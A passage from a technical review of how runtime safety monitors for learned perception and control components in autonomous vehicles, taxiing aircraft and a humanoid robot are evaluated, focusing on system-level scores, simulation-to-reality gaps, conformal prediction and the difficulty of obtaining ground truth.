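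*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports how often interventions were necessary. Its simulated aircraft taxied in X-Plane and had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Heavy weather began to degrade the perception network's estimates 13 to 19 seconds into a run. The monitor compared each camera image with a reconstruction by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and does badly on unfamiliar ones. The aircraft braked to a stop when the monitor raised an alarm. More than 80% of the interrupted runs would otherwise have ended in failure. Only a simulator can supply this figure directly, but the figure also depends on how many runs the experimenters chose to include bad weather in.

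### Scoring the effect on the whole system

Most evaluations check whether a monitor detects the errors of a learned component. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring what the monitor does for the system instead. They give every run a safety score S, which falls if there is an accident, and a mission score M, which rises as the system makes progress. They then define three quantities, each averaged over all situations:

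- **Safety gain** = S with the monitor − S without it
- **Residual hazard** = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- **Availability cost** = M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that the perception errors cause. If a car would crash in 15 of 100 runs without a monitor, the monitor prevents 9 of these crashes, and each crash counts as a loss of 1, the safety gain is 0.09 and the residual hazard is 0.06.

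All three scores require ground truth. To calculate the safety gain, a tester has to know whether the same run would end in an accident with the monitor and whether it would without it, and no one can drive the same stretch of real road twice under identical conditions. The residual hazard also requires the output of a perfect perception system, which means knowing what was really there. The availability cost requires knowing how much further the system would have travelled if the monitor had not intervened. Outside a simulator, testers have to approximate these quantities, usually with labelled images.

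Guerin and colleagues compared the approximation with the full calculation in CARLA. A simulated car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car had a neural network for detecting pedestrians and braked if one appeared in its path. The monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost contrast or if detections appeared too suddenly to be plausible. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations with camera faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. They calculated the scores in two ways:

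| Score | Counting detection errors | Counting accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

When Guerin and colleagues counted accidents, the monitor prevented only half of them and reduced the car's availability by 80%. The monitor looks good under the usual method, which counts detection errors, because it caught about three-quarters of the errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of the frames.

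The availability cost was high mainly because a single alarm ended the run. The monitor raised an alarm on about a quarter of all frames, and each run could last 220 frames, so the car rarely got far. Even an alarm about an actual detection error could be unnecessary, for example if the network had missed a pedestrian who was never in danger.

These system-level scores also rely on simplifications. The car stopped instantly when the monitor raised an alarm, which makes the safety gain too high. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so the availability cost is probably too high as well. There were also few accidents to measure. Judging by the scores, eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented four of those.

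The same pattern appeared when Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects unsafe landing zones for a drone in an emergency. They used 420 aerial images, including artificially degraded copies. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they counted unsafe zones, but only about a third when they counted where the drone would finally land. A false alarm can itself be dangerous, because if the monitor wrongly rejects a good landing zone, the drone may have to open its parachute wherever it happens to be.

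### Inputs that a real car would have to estimate

CARLA can report the exact position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle, which makes it easy to build a monitor that depends on them. Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros, in *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, monitored a simulated car with adaptive cruise control as it followed another car. The monitor checked whether the car kept a safe distance D:

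D = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the speed of the following car and u is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the following car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at c. Zapridou and colleagues set a to 5.4 m/s², b to 2.9 m/s² and c to 9.8 m/s². They set ρ to 0.05 seconds, which is one simulation step, and the simulator paused while the monitor computed.

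If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 51.4 metres. If the car in front is actually travelling at 18 m/s but a sensor measures 20 m/s, the true safe distance is 55.3 metres, so the monitor's figure is 3.9 metres too short. When the cars are 53 metres apart, the monitor wrongly reports that the distance is safe. A test that took u directly from the simulator would not reveal this error.

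Zapridou and colleagues used their monitor to validate a design, and exact values are appropriate for that. With one set of controller settings, the car stopped too close to the car in front at a red light and stayed there for more than 300 steps, or 15 seconds. With another set, it was only slightly too close and quickly corrected the distance. Exact data made this comparison reliable, but it would be a mistake to cite the monitor's accuracy in CARLA as evidence of how well it would work on a road.

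*EvoEye* tests similar rules on realistic inputs, using positions and speeds from the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. One rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (the source of the formula above), detected 31.8% of the dangerous frames on a simulated highway and 26.9% at an intersection when its threshold was set to flag 5% of safe frames. A simpler rule based on the time to collision detected almost none when it was limited to flagging 1% of safe frames. *EvoEye* suggests that perception errors may be one cause. Another is that traffic can look the same before a harmless manoeuvre and a dangerous one. *EvoEye* did not repeat the test with exact positions, so its results cannot show how much each cause contributed.

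### Signals that are too clean

Some inputs that exist on a real machine contain fewer errors in simulation. In the TaxiNet experiment, for example, the simulated skid-mark signal was a yes-or-no value that was always correct. On a real aircraft, the camera or map that supplied it could be wrong.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after ten marked readings in a row, and a real sensor detects the marks correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of ten correct readings in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. On a long stretch of marks, the monitor would need 13.4 readings on average, instead of the 10 it would need with a perfect sensor. If the sensor were right only 80% of the time, the average would rise to almost 42 readings, by which time the aircraft could have left the runway. The simulated score would be the same for all three sensors, because the simulation contains no sensor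 errors.

Developers could add artificial errors to the signal before training the monitor. The learning algorithm might then produce a more tolerant rule, such as seven marked readings out of ten. But to make the errors realistic, developers would have to measure how often the real sensor fails and whether its errors are independent, since a wet runway could hide the marks for many readings in a row.

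Similar simplifications affect driving simulators. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated lidar based on a commercial model, but modified it because simulating the real device would have taken too much computing power. The version of CARLA they used also offered cameras that output the exact distance and category of every object. A monitor that used either output would receive correct information that real perception software often gets wrong.

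*EvoEye* avoids part of this problem. Some earlier tests of Apollo bypassed its perception software and supplied the true positions of other vehicles. *EvoEye* instead passes simulated camera and lidar data through the complete software, so Apollo makes its own perception errors. Because those data are simulated, though, the errors may differ from the ones Apollo would make with real sensors. Measuring that difference requires comparing simulated and physical tests.

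### EvoEye's results and the choice of scenarios

*EvoEye* is one of the more careful simulation studies because it also reports false alarms and lead times. Its monitor is a small neural network that predicts whether the car will collide within the next three seconds. It combines ten frames of signals from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules. The tests cover a highway, where six other vehicles overtake, cut in or brake suddenly, and an intersection without protected turns, where five other vehicles cross or turn in front of the car.

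The most sophisticated of the existing monitors in the comparison was SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, like the taxiing monitor described above, and smooths the reconstruction error over time. The table shows results with thresholds set to flag about 5% of safe frames:

| Result | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100 | 177 |
| Runs with a collision | 25 | 92 |
| Dangerous frames flagged by *EvoEye*'s monitor | 47.0% | 76.3% |
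| Dangerous frames flagged by SelfOracle | 30.6% | 52.5% |
| Flagged frames that were dangerous, *EvoEye*'s monitor | 20.4% | 56.3% |
| Average lead time, *EvoEye*'s monitor | 2.31 s | 2.48 s |
| Average lead time, SelfOracle | 1.10 s | 1.67 s |

The average lead times would be long enough for the car in the earlier braking example, which needed 1.67 seconds to stop. But some alarms gave less warning than average, and the averages exclude collisions that the monitors missed. An alarm counted only after three flagged frames in a row.

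The ranking depends on how many frames in a row the monitor must flag. If one is enough, SelfOracle detects 97.3% of the highway collisions and *EvoEye*'s monitor detects 81.3%. If ten are required, SelfOracle detects 12.0% and *EvoEye*'s monitor 34.7%. *EvoEye*'s monitor is therefore more consistent.

*EvoEye* also improves the monitor with a program that searches for scenarios in which the monitor makes large errors, runs them in the simulator and adds the results to the training data. The program tries variations of scenarios that have already exposed errors, but moves elsewhere once it has sampled an area thoroughly. This raised the share of dangerous frames the monitor flagged from 47.0% to 53.9% on the highway, but only from 76.3% to 77.6% at the intersection.

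The gains were larger on a set of difficult scenarios. On the highway, the F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous frames flagged and the share of flagged frames that were dangerous, rose from 36.5% to 52.1%. This overstates the improvement, because the set consisted of collisions that the original monitor had missed at a stricter threshold, and any other monitor would tend to do better on such a set. Retraining on randomly chosen scenarios also raised the score, to 40.7%. Comparing 52.1% with 40.7% is fairer and still favours the targeted search.

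The paper acknowledges that the results come from one driving system in simulation and may not carry over to real roads. Real sensors, vehicles and traffic could change the signals the monitor relies on. The paper also notes that a three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

The test is also limited by how often collisions occurred. Both situations had 59 dangerous frames per collision, and the horizon was three seconds, so the frame rate must have been about 20 per second. The highway test therefore covered about 46 minutes of driving, with a collision every 110 seconds on average. At the intersection, a collision occurred every 34 seconds on average.

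Frequent collisions are useful for training and for measuring missed alarms, but they make the alarms look much more reliable than they would be in normal traffic. Suppose a car would collide once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the monitor's error rates stay the same as in the highway test. In those 1,000 hours, the monitor would correctly flag about 28 frames and falsely flag 3.6 million. Only about one flagged frame in 130,000 would be dangerous, compared with one in five in the test.

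The false alarm rate might be lower in ordinary driving, much of which is less complicated than these scenarios. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would also reduce false alarms, though the monitor would then miss more collisions. But the false alarm rate would have to fall enormously to make up for how much rarer collisions are in ordinary driving than in the test. A published share of correct alarms is therefore meaningful only together with the share of dangerous situations in the test.

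The choice of scenarios also determines which failures a developer can find. In their earlier study of TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues added an artificial tyre mark to the simulated runway and varied its position and appearance. The mark had a negligible effect, so they removed it to simplify the experiments. A year later, Torfah and colleagues found that long stretches of skid marks did matter. The results are compatible, because one mark is not the same as a long stretch that covers the centreline. But a developer who relied only on the earlier test could reasonably have concluded that a monitor could ignore runway marks.

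Some tests define in advance which inputs are dangerous. Guerin and colleagues describe evaluations in which testers alter some images, for example by changing the brightness, and count every altered image as a threat. A monitor then gets credit for flagging an altered image that the network would have handled correctly, and is not penalized for accepting an ordinary image that the network gets wrong. The score measures how well the monitor recognizes the alterations, which is useful only if the altered images are the ones the network gets wrong.

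### A monitor that loses its value when the controller improves

Developers often retrain a learned controller after they have tested its monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues show why the old test may no longer apply. If it did apply, developers could calculate the whole system's accident rate by multiplying the rate of dangerous situations by the share that the monitor fails to handle.

Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive in CARLA and saved five versions of it at different stages of training. A separate monitor used lidar to track obstacles and braked if the car came too close to one. The monitor contained no learned components and did not change. They tested every version of the network on 2,400 scenarios, with four levels of traffic.

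The program first simulated each run without the monitor and recorded the controller's actions. If the car crashed, the program replayed the same actions with the monitor active, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Any earlier alarm counted as false. This procedure ensures that the monitor faces the same hazard. If it could brake earlier, a false alarm might slow the car so that it never met the hazard.

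The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented. The table compares the second version of the controller with the fifth, which had received the most training:

| Traffic and measure | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal: coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Normal: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
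| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles: coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The additional training made the controller considerably safer without the monitor. But the controller mostly learned to avoid crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway, and more of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. In heavy vehicle traffic, the training reduced crashes by 26% without the monitor but increased them by 18% with it.

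A developer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have expected 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174, so the estimate would have been 39% too low. The monitor still prevented many crashes with every version of the controller, but it was less useful than the earlier tests suggested.

Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was far too dangerous to be realistic, and that the experiment does not show how common this effect is. The monitors in the experiment also could not cause accidents, although on a real road, sudden braking after a false alarm could lead to a rear-end collision. The study therefore shows only that improving a controller can reduce its monitor's coverage enough to make the whole system less safe, so developers cannot rule this out without testing the new controller and the monitor together.

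The same problem could arise with TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues had already shown that retraining could remove the shadow's effect. With the retrained network, many of the simpler monitor's alarms on clear afternoons would be false, and its training would not have covered any new weaknesses.

### Failures that only closed-loop simulation reveals

Simulation can also correct results that are too favourable. Haq and colleagues, whose study Ferreira and colleagues summarize, compared two ways of testing a learned component. In offline tests, the component processed a fixed set of data. In closed-loop simulation, its outputs controlled the vehicle and so affected its later inputs. The offline results were more optimistic because they missed several safety violations that appeared in the simulation.

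Suppose one steering network's errors alternate between one degree left and one degree right, while another network always errs one degree to the left. Both have the same average absolute error in an offline test. In a closed loop, the alternating errors largely cancel out, but the constant error can carry the vehicle off the road. The vehicle also reaches positions that recordings of normal driving do not contain, and the network may make larger errors there.

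Guerin and colleagues' test with pedestrians is consistent with this finding. The monitor scored favourably when it was checked frame by frame, but unfavourably when its alarms were allowed to stop the car. A closed-loop simulation therefore does not necessarily flatter a monitor more than an offline test does. It can reveal how errors and alarms accumulate, even if its images and sensors are imperfect. The realism of the simulated signals is a separate problem, which a better feedback loop does not fix.

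### Conformal prediction and the size of the shift

The main technical response to unrealistic simulations is to give the monitor a statistical margin that allows for the difference between simulation and reality. Conformal prediction, which Skurka and colleagues used in their comparison, is a starting point. It uses a separate calibration set to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

Suppose developers have 99 new simulated runs that ended in a violation. For each run, they record the highest risk estimate that the monitor produced early enough to be useful. They set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest of these 99 values. If the next violation comes from the same distribution, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. The probability that it falls below the threshold and causes a missed alarm is therefore at most 5%.

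This guarantee holds for any monitor, however inaccurate, but if the monitor is poor, the threshold will be so low that the monitor raises many false alarms. The guarantee also applies only on average across violations, so the monitor could still miss most of those that happen in fog if fog is rare.

Two studies of aircraft taxiing use conformal prediction in this way. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* tests it in X-Plane. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to a network that assigns each camera image to one of 15 combinations of position and heading, using calibration images from a simulated set-up. The guarantees cover further runs from the same simulated distribution, but not necessarily runs on a real runway, where violations may come from a different distribution.

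Robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. One way to measure this is the total variation distance introduced earlier, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A missed alarm is such an event. If its probability is at most α in simulation, and the distance between simulation and reality is at most ε, then:

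probability of a missed alarm in reality ≤ α + ε

To guarantee at most 5% missed alarms when ε is 3%, the developers must set α to 2%. In the example, they would use the second-lowest value as the threshold instead of the fifth-lowest. The lower threshold produces more false alarms. If ε is 5% or more, the only way to keep the guarantee is to raise an alarm every time.

The method therefore needs a reliable upper limit on ε, which simulated data cannot provide. More simulated runs would give developers a more precise picture of the simulator, but no information about how it differs from the road. If developers want at most 5% missed alarms and assume that ε is 1%, they will set α to 4%. If ε is really 20%, the missed-alarm rate could be as high as 24%.

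A shift in how often conditions occur is easier to correct. Suppose it rains in a third of the simulated runs but only a tenth of the time at a particular airport. If nothing else differs, developers can give each rainy run a weight of 0.3 and each dry run a weight of 1.35 when they choose the threshold. They know the simulated frequencies exactly, because they specified them, and can get the real ones from weather records. But weighting cannot correct a simulator that renders wet runways unrealistically.

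To measure ε, developers need data from the real system. They can compare just the monitor's risk estimates, since the threshold depends only on those. The distributions of these estimates may be much more similar than those of complete camera images, which could differ so much that ε is close to 1. However, a guarantee about missed alarms concerns the estimates that precede real violations, and developers used a simulator because they had too few real violations. If they had enough to measure ε accurately, they could use them to calibrate the monitor directly.

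## Tests on recorded data and physical machines

The most direct way to find out how well a simulated score predicts real performance is to score the same monitor both in a simulator and outside it. None of the four monitor studies described below does this, so they don't measure how much a score changes. One scored its monitors only on synthetic images, one gives figures only for simulation, and two tested monitors on real vehicles without scoring them. They do give some idea of which of a monitor's inputs change outside the simulator, and of how hard it is to score a monitor there.

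### Ground truth without a simulator

To score a monitor on real data, testers must know whether each alarm was justified and whether the monitor missed anything. They can ask people to label recordings, measure the true values with a more accurate reference sensor, or stage situations whose outcome they know in advance.

Even a few labelling mistakes can distort a monitor's score when failures are rare. Suppose a network makes an error on 100 of 10,000 images, and a perfect monitor flags exactly those 100. If labelling mistakes reverse the verdict on 1% of the images, testers will count 99 correct outputs as errors and one real error as correct. The monitor will have flagged only 99 of the 198 apparent errors, so it will seem to miss half. Testers could recheck the cases where the monitor and the labels disagree, but rechecking only those would inflate a less accurate monitor's score, because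 labelling mistakes that agree with the monitor would stay in the data.

Reference sensors have errors too. If a sensor measures an aircraft's cross-track error to within 0.2 m, a reading between 1.3 and 1.7 m can't show whether the aircraft exceeded Boeing's 1.5 m limit. Testers can leave out these borderline cases, but that will raise the monitor's score, because they are the cases it is most likely to misjudge. A worse problem arises if the monitor and the reference use the same kind of sensor. One of Cofer's monitors for TaxiNet relies on satellite positioning. If the reference did too, a shared error could make both report 1.4 m when the aircraft was 1.7 m off the line. The test would then count the monitor as correct when it should have raised an alarm.

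In a staged test, testers know whether the monitor should intervene because they arranged the scene. A car that drives straight at a box will hit it unless something intervenes, so a stop is justified. After an intervention in ordinary driving, nobody can be sure that it was justified. But staged tests provide little information about false alarms in ordinary driving. Testers also need many runs, and each one takes time. A monitor that misses half of all obstacles has an even chance of passing a single trial. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 5% of obstacles of a certain kind, testers would need 59 successful trials in a row.

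Real vehicles also produce more data than anyone can label. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports that one test vehicle's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. In its design, the car starts recording when a monitor raises an alarm. Testers can use such recordings to count false alarms but not missed hazards, because a monitor that misses a hazard does not start the recording. To estimate how many hazards the monitor misses, they would also need recordings whose timing does not depend on it.

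### Monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues tested monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set of LARD, a dataset for this task, contains both synthetic images and real footage, so it could have supported a direct comparison between the two. They used only the 2,212 synthetic images, because they had trained the network on synthetic images and wanted to avoid adapting it to real ones.

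They built one monitor for each of the three forms of monitoring they distinguish:

- **The operating conditions monitor** checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range for which the engineers designed the network.
- **The image statistics monitor** measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
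- **The network monitor** looks at values inside the network just before its output, and rejects an image if they differ from those the network produced during correct detections.

The network draws a box around the runway. Dario and colleagues counted the box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. The table gives results per 1,000 images, 202 of which the network got wrong by this strict standard. The last column, calculated from these results, shows how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

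| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 41 |
| Image statistics | 41 | 150 | 39 |
| Network | 40 | 66 | 21 |
| All three together | 97 | 311 | 82 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the good images. Two of them did hardly better than chance, partly because of their purpose, since an aircraft outside the permitted range should not rely on the network even if the network finds the runway. The network monitor, which looks for signs of actual errors, caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical systems.

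The operating conditions monitor also had more accurate inputs than a real aircraft could supply. LARD stores the position and angles for each synthetic image, and the monitor used these values directly. Dario and colleagues assume that a real aircraft would get them from satellite and inertial sensors. At the closest permitted distance, about 150 metres from the runway, the permitted range of approach angles spans only about 4 metres of altitude. An altitude error of just over 2 metres could therefore make the monitor reject an aircraft flying exactly in the middle of that range.

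In another experiment, Dario and colleagues added artificial brightness, blur, fog and noise to the same images, at three levels of severity. The image statistics monitor caught every error at the highest level of noise, but only because it rejected every image. In the heaviest fog, the network still found the runway in 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected 94% of those. By contrast, the network monitor caught only 6% of the errors at the highest level of noise.

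The image statistics monitor rejected 19% of the unaltered images, but 81% after the mildest change in brightness and 99.8% after the mildest addition of noise. Every real camera produces some noise, and the brightness of its images is unlikely to match that of the synthetic training images. If these differences were as large as the artificial ones, the monitor would reject almost every real image, whether or not the network had found the runway. Engineers could reset the thresholds using real images, but the score on synthetic images would no longer apply because it was measured with the old thresholds.

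Testing on the real footage would also depend on accurate labels. Suppose a distant runway fills a box 40 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, and the network marks it perfectly. If a person labelling the image places the box 4 pixels too far to the right and 2 pixels too low, the two boxes have only 68% overlap, so the test counts the network's answer as an error. On a box ten times as wide and high, the same labelling error would give 96% overlap. Labelling errors would therefore distort the results most for distant runways.

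The number of images can also overstate how much evidence there is. The 2,212 test images show 79 runways, an average of 28 images each. Images of the same runway are very similar, so Dario and colleagues kept each runway's images together when they divided their training data. A recording of a real landing has the same problem, because hundreds of consecutive frames may all show a single failure.

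### A humanoid robot in simulation and on hardware

Feng, Singh and colleagues come closer to a comparison in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026). They trained a monitor in simulation and ran it without further training on a physical Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot has a controller for walking and a fallback controller for keeping its balance. The monitor estimates whether the fallback could still bring the robot to a steady upright position within three seconds. It switches to the fallback if recovery seems unlikely, or if the situation is too different from its training data for a reliable estimate.

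The training data had to include many ways of almost falling. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a second program to push the simulated robot and alter its hip movements until it reached unfamiliar positions from which it might still recover. They could not place the robot in random positions, because its feet might overlap with the ground and the simulator would then compute impossible forces. With the second program, the monitor recognized 89% of the recoverable states in a test set of hard pushes, up from 67%, and 94% of the states it judged recoverable were in fact recoverable.

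Feng and colleagues obtained the ground truth for this test by restarting the simulation 100 times from each state and letting the fallback try to recover, but a physical test shows only one outcome for each stumble.

Feng and colleagues then let the monitor control when the simulated robot switched to the fallback. They pushed the walking robot's torso, pelvis or foot for a random time up to a set maximum, and ran 4,096 trials for each maximum. They also tested a degraded walking controller with heavy sensor noise and sensor failures. All figures in the table come from simulation:

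| Walking controller | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the healthy controller, the monitor predicted every fall, but under the hardest pushes it reduced falls by only 27% because the fallback could not prevent the others. With the degraded controller, the monitor prevented most falls. However, it intervened in 93% of the runs without pushes, although only 35% of these runs would have ended in a fall, so more than half of them contained an unnecessary intervention.

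Under the hardest pushes, the average lead time was 0.58 seconds. Feng and colleagues measured it from when the monitor's confidence that the robot would fall was high to when the robot's torso hit the ground. The monitor switches to the balancing controller at a much lower threshold, so the 0.58 seconds is the time left for limiting the damage, for example by bracing, rather than for regaining balance.

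Feng and colleagues provide pictures and a video of the physical robot, which they describe as a qualitative demonstration. The demonstration shows that the monitor can run on the real machine, but it includes no fall rate, false alarm rate or lead time to compare with the simulated ones.

The monitor uses the speed of the robot's body and its height above the ground. This input also changes on the physical robot, where a small neural network estimates both values from internal sensors. If these estimates lagged during a hard push, the monitor would underestimate how fast the robot was falling, and the alarm would come later than in simulation.

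Feng and colleagues expect the physical robot to fall less often than the simulated one. In training and testing, they randomly varied ground friction, the robot's mass, its motor response and the sensor noise. A physical robot has only one combination of these properties, which may be easier to handle than many of the simulated ones. This assumes that the real values lie well within the simulated ranges and that the simulation leaves out nothing else that matters.

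A physical test could check this prediction, but the healthy controller would require a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in falls from 12.2% to 8.9% at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 1,400 pushes with the monitor and 1,400 without it, and the robot would fall almost 300 times. The degraded controller would need far less testing because the monitor makes a bigger difference. Just over 40 runs with the monitor and the same number without it would be enough to detect a drop from 35.0% to 10.6%, with about 20 falls in total. This smaller test would show whether the monitor's main benefit also occurs on the physical robot, but it would not give an accurate fall rate for the healthy controller.

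### The Dependability Cage on full-size vehicles

The Connected Dependability Cage is a monitoring system for automated vehicles, developed at Clausthal University of Technology. In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues tested a version for parcel delivery. The monitor uses speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone that covers the vehicle's braking path. If lidar detects an obstacle in this zone, the monitor triggers an emergency stop. It also stops the vehicle if a camera image is too blurred.

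Aniculaesei and colleagues moved their monitor from a one-eighth-scale model car on an indoor track to PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle, on an outdoor test track. The monitor needed considerable changes even though both machines are physical. PLUTO's eight lidar units produced far more data and more noise, including "ghost points" where there was no real object. The team added a filter that ignores points according to their height and a program that groups nearby points into objects. They also changed the shape and size of the safe zone because PLUTO moved differently from the model.

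After these changes, PLUTO stopped at least a metre before a stationary obstacle at speeds of about 5 to 20 km/h, and drove several laps without an unnecessary stop. But Aniculaesei and colleagues adjusted the settings during the tests to get this result, so the trial shows that suitable settings exist for this track and obstacle, but not how well they would work elsewhere. Filtering can also remove real obstacles, as the certified control car trial was set up to show. Aniculaesei and colleagues acknowledge that their height filter does not always separate the ground from relevant objects.

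The low speeds also left the monitor plenty of time. From 20 km/h, the car in the earlier braking example would stop in 2.6 metres instead of 33.3. An obstacle that the lidar can easily detect a few metres away may also be much harder to detect at 40 metres.

Some unnecessary stops require human help. In the laboratory, the model car stopped at a narrow section of road because the road's edges were inside its safe zone. A remote operator then switched it to a slower mode with a smaller zone, and it drove through. In another test, leaves covered the camera. The operator could see the problem but not fix it, so the delivery worker was to remove the leaves. On the outdoor track, Aniculaesei and colleagues tested only parts of this delivery scenario, each separately.

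A later version of the monitor focuses on perception errors. Aslam and colleagues installed it in a Volkswagen ID.3 and staged two scenes in a car park. In one, they placed a box with a picture of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera software classified the picture as a truck, but the lidar software did not recognize a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

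The stop was justified because a real box was in the way, but the test does not show that the monitor could identify which sensor was right. The design calls for several perception programs and accepts an object only if a majority of them confirm it. With just two programs, the monitor can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it by a vote. It would also miss an obstacle that both programs failed to detect, because their outputs would agree.

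In the other scene, a person lay on the road. A neural network that detects unfamiliar images flagged the person because the training data contained no pedestrians lying down, and the vehicle stopped. Aslam and colleagues added the recording to the perception software's training data and repeated the scene. The software then recognized the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm.

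The repeated scene was very similar to the recording used for retraining, so it does not show whether the software would recognize a different person in a different position. Because the person was still in the vehicle's path, the ordinary driving software had to stop the vehicle when the monitor raised no alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore safe only if the rest of the system responds correctly. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative. They tested each monitor separately and had not yet validated the automatic switch to the simpler perception software meant as the fallback.

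### What carries over from simulation

The lack of paired scores is unusual for driving research. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce this gap, 132 of which directly compared simulated and real results. One of those, by Stocco and colleagues, compares a small physical car with its digital twin, a virtual copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite it as evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the real world. They also warn that results from small cars may not apply to full-size ones, which fits the experience with PLUTO.

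Most of these comparisons cover only part of the sequence from a sensor error to an accident. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies measured more than one of these, and three measured all four. A more realistic simulated image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can determine whether it stops before an obstacle. Comparing images alone therefore cannot show whether a monitor's alarms will still be correct.

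Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run the same tests in simulation and in reality, and report every combination of results. The combinations matter because equal totals can hide disagreements. Suppose testers stage 100 hazards in both settings, and a monitor detects 80 in each setting but only 65 in both. It then detects 15 hazards only in simulation and another 15 only in reality. The simulated detection rate matches the real one, but a developer who used the simulator to check whether the monitor detects a particular hazard would get the wrong answer for 30 of the 100.

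Existing research would supply little of the material for such a benchmark. Only seven of the 235 studies report a public dataset. According to the review's main classification, no study addresses the reality gap in localization (a vehicle's estimate of its own position), although seven studies include position estimates among their research targets. This omission matters for monitors that compare a network's output with satellite positioning or check whether an aircraft is within a permitted range.

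A compromise is to connect physical equipment to a simulation, as researchers did in 56 of the studies. For example, a real car can drive on an empty track while its software receives virtual traffic. Testers know exactly where each virtual vehicle is, and a collision with one harms nobody. Such a test of a monitor would include the real delays of the car's computer and brakes, but not the errors that real sensors make when observing other vehicles, because the sensor data for the virtual vehicles are simulated. Three other studies address part of this problem with chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray around real sensors.

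Practitioners make a similar distinction between what a simulator can and cannot test. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. Interviewees said that a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans and controls its movements, but unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. They mentioned that materials, reflections, lighting and shadows are hard to simulate. A simulator can reveal such a problem, as the shadow that misled TaxiNet shows, but this example does not show that a simulator reproduces the problem accurately enough to measure how often it occurs.

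One interviewee added that a neural network can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's computer. To make it small and fast enough, they may store its numbers less precisely or remove parts of it. This gives the interviewee's company a reason to test the network again after conversion. The same would apply to a learned monitor, and to a monitor that reads values inside the network, like the one for runway detection, because conversion can change those values.

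The interviewees were a small group of nine, seven of them existing contacts of the research team, and the interviews were about testing whole driving systems, not monitors. Still, if the interviewees are right, simulated scores should be most reliable for monitors that depend on the car's own movements and least reliable for those that depend on perception. *EvoEye*'s monitor uses both kinds of signal, so its score could change a lot or very little outside simulation, depending on which signals it relies on most.

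The interviews also show that data that is observable in principle can be hard to obtain. One interviewee said that preparing a vehicle for testing can take considerable work and require special equipment to access its internal signals. Another described critical failures that occur only occasionally and that testers cannot reproduce under the same conditions. A third had trouble obtaining complete logs from vehicles in other countries, where the law may restrict data transfers. If part of a log is missing, testers may be unable to tell whether a monitor misjudged the situation or never received the data that would have revealed the danger.

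## Deployed systems and accident investigations

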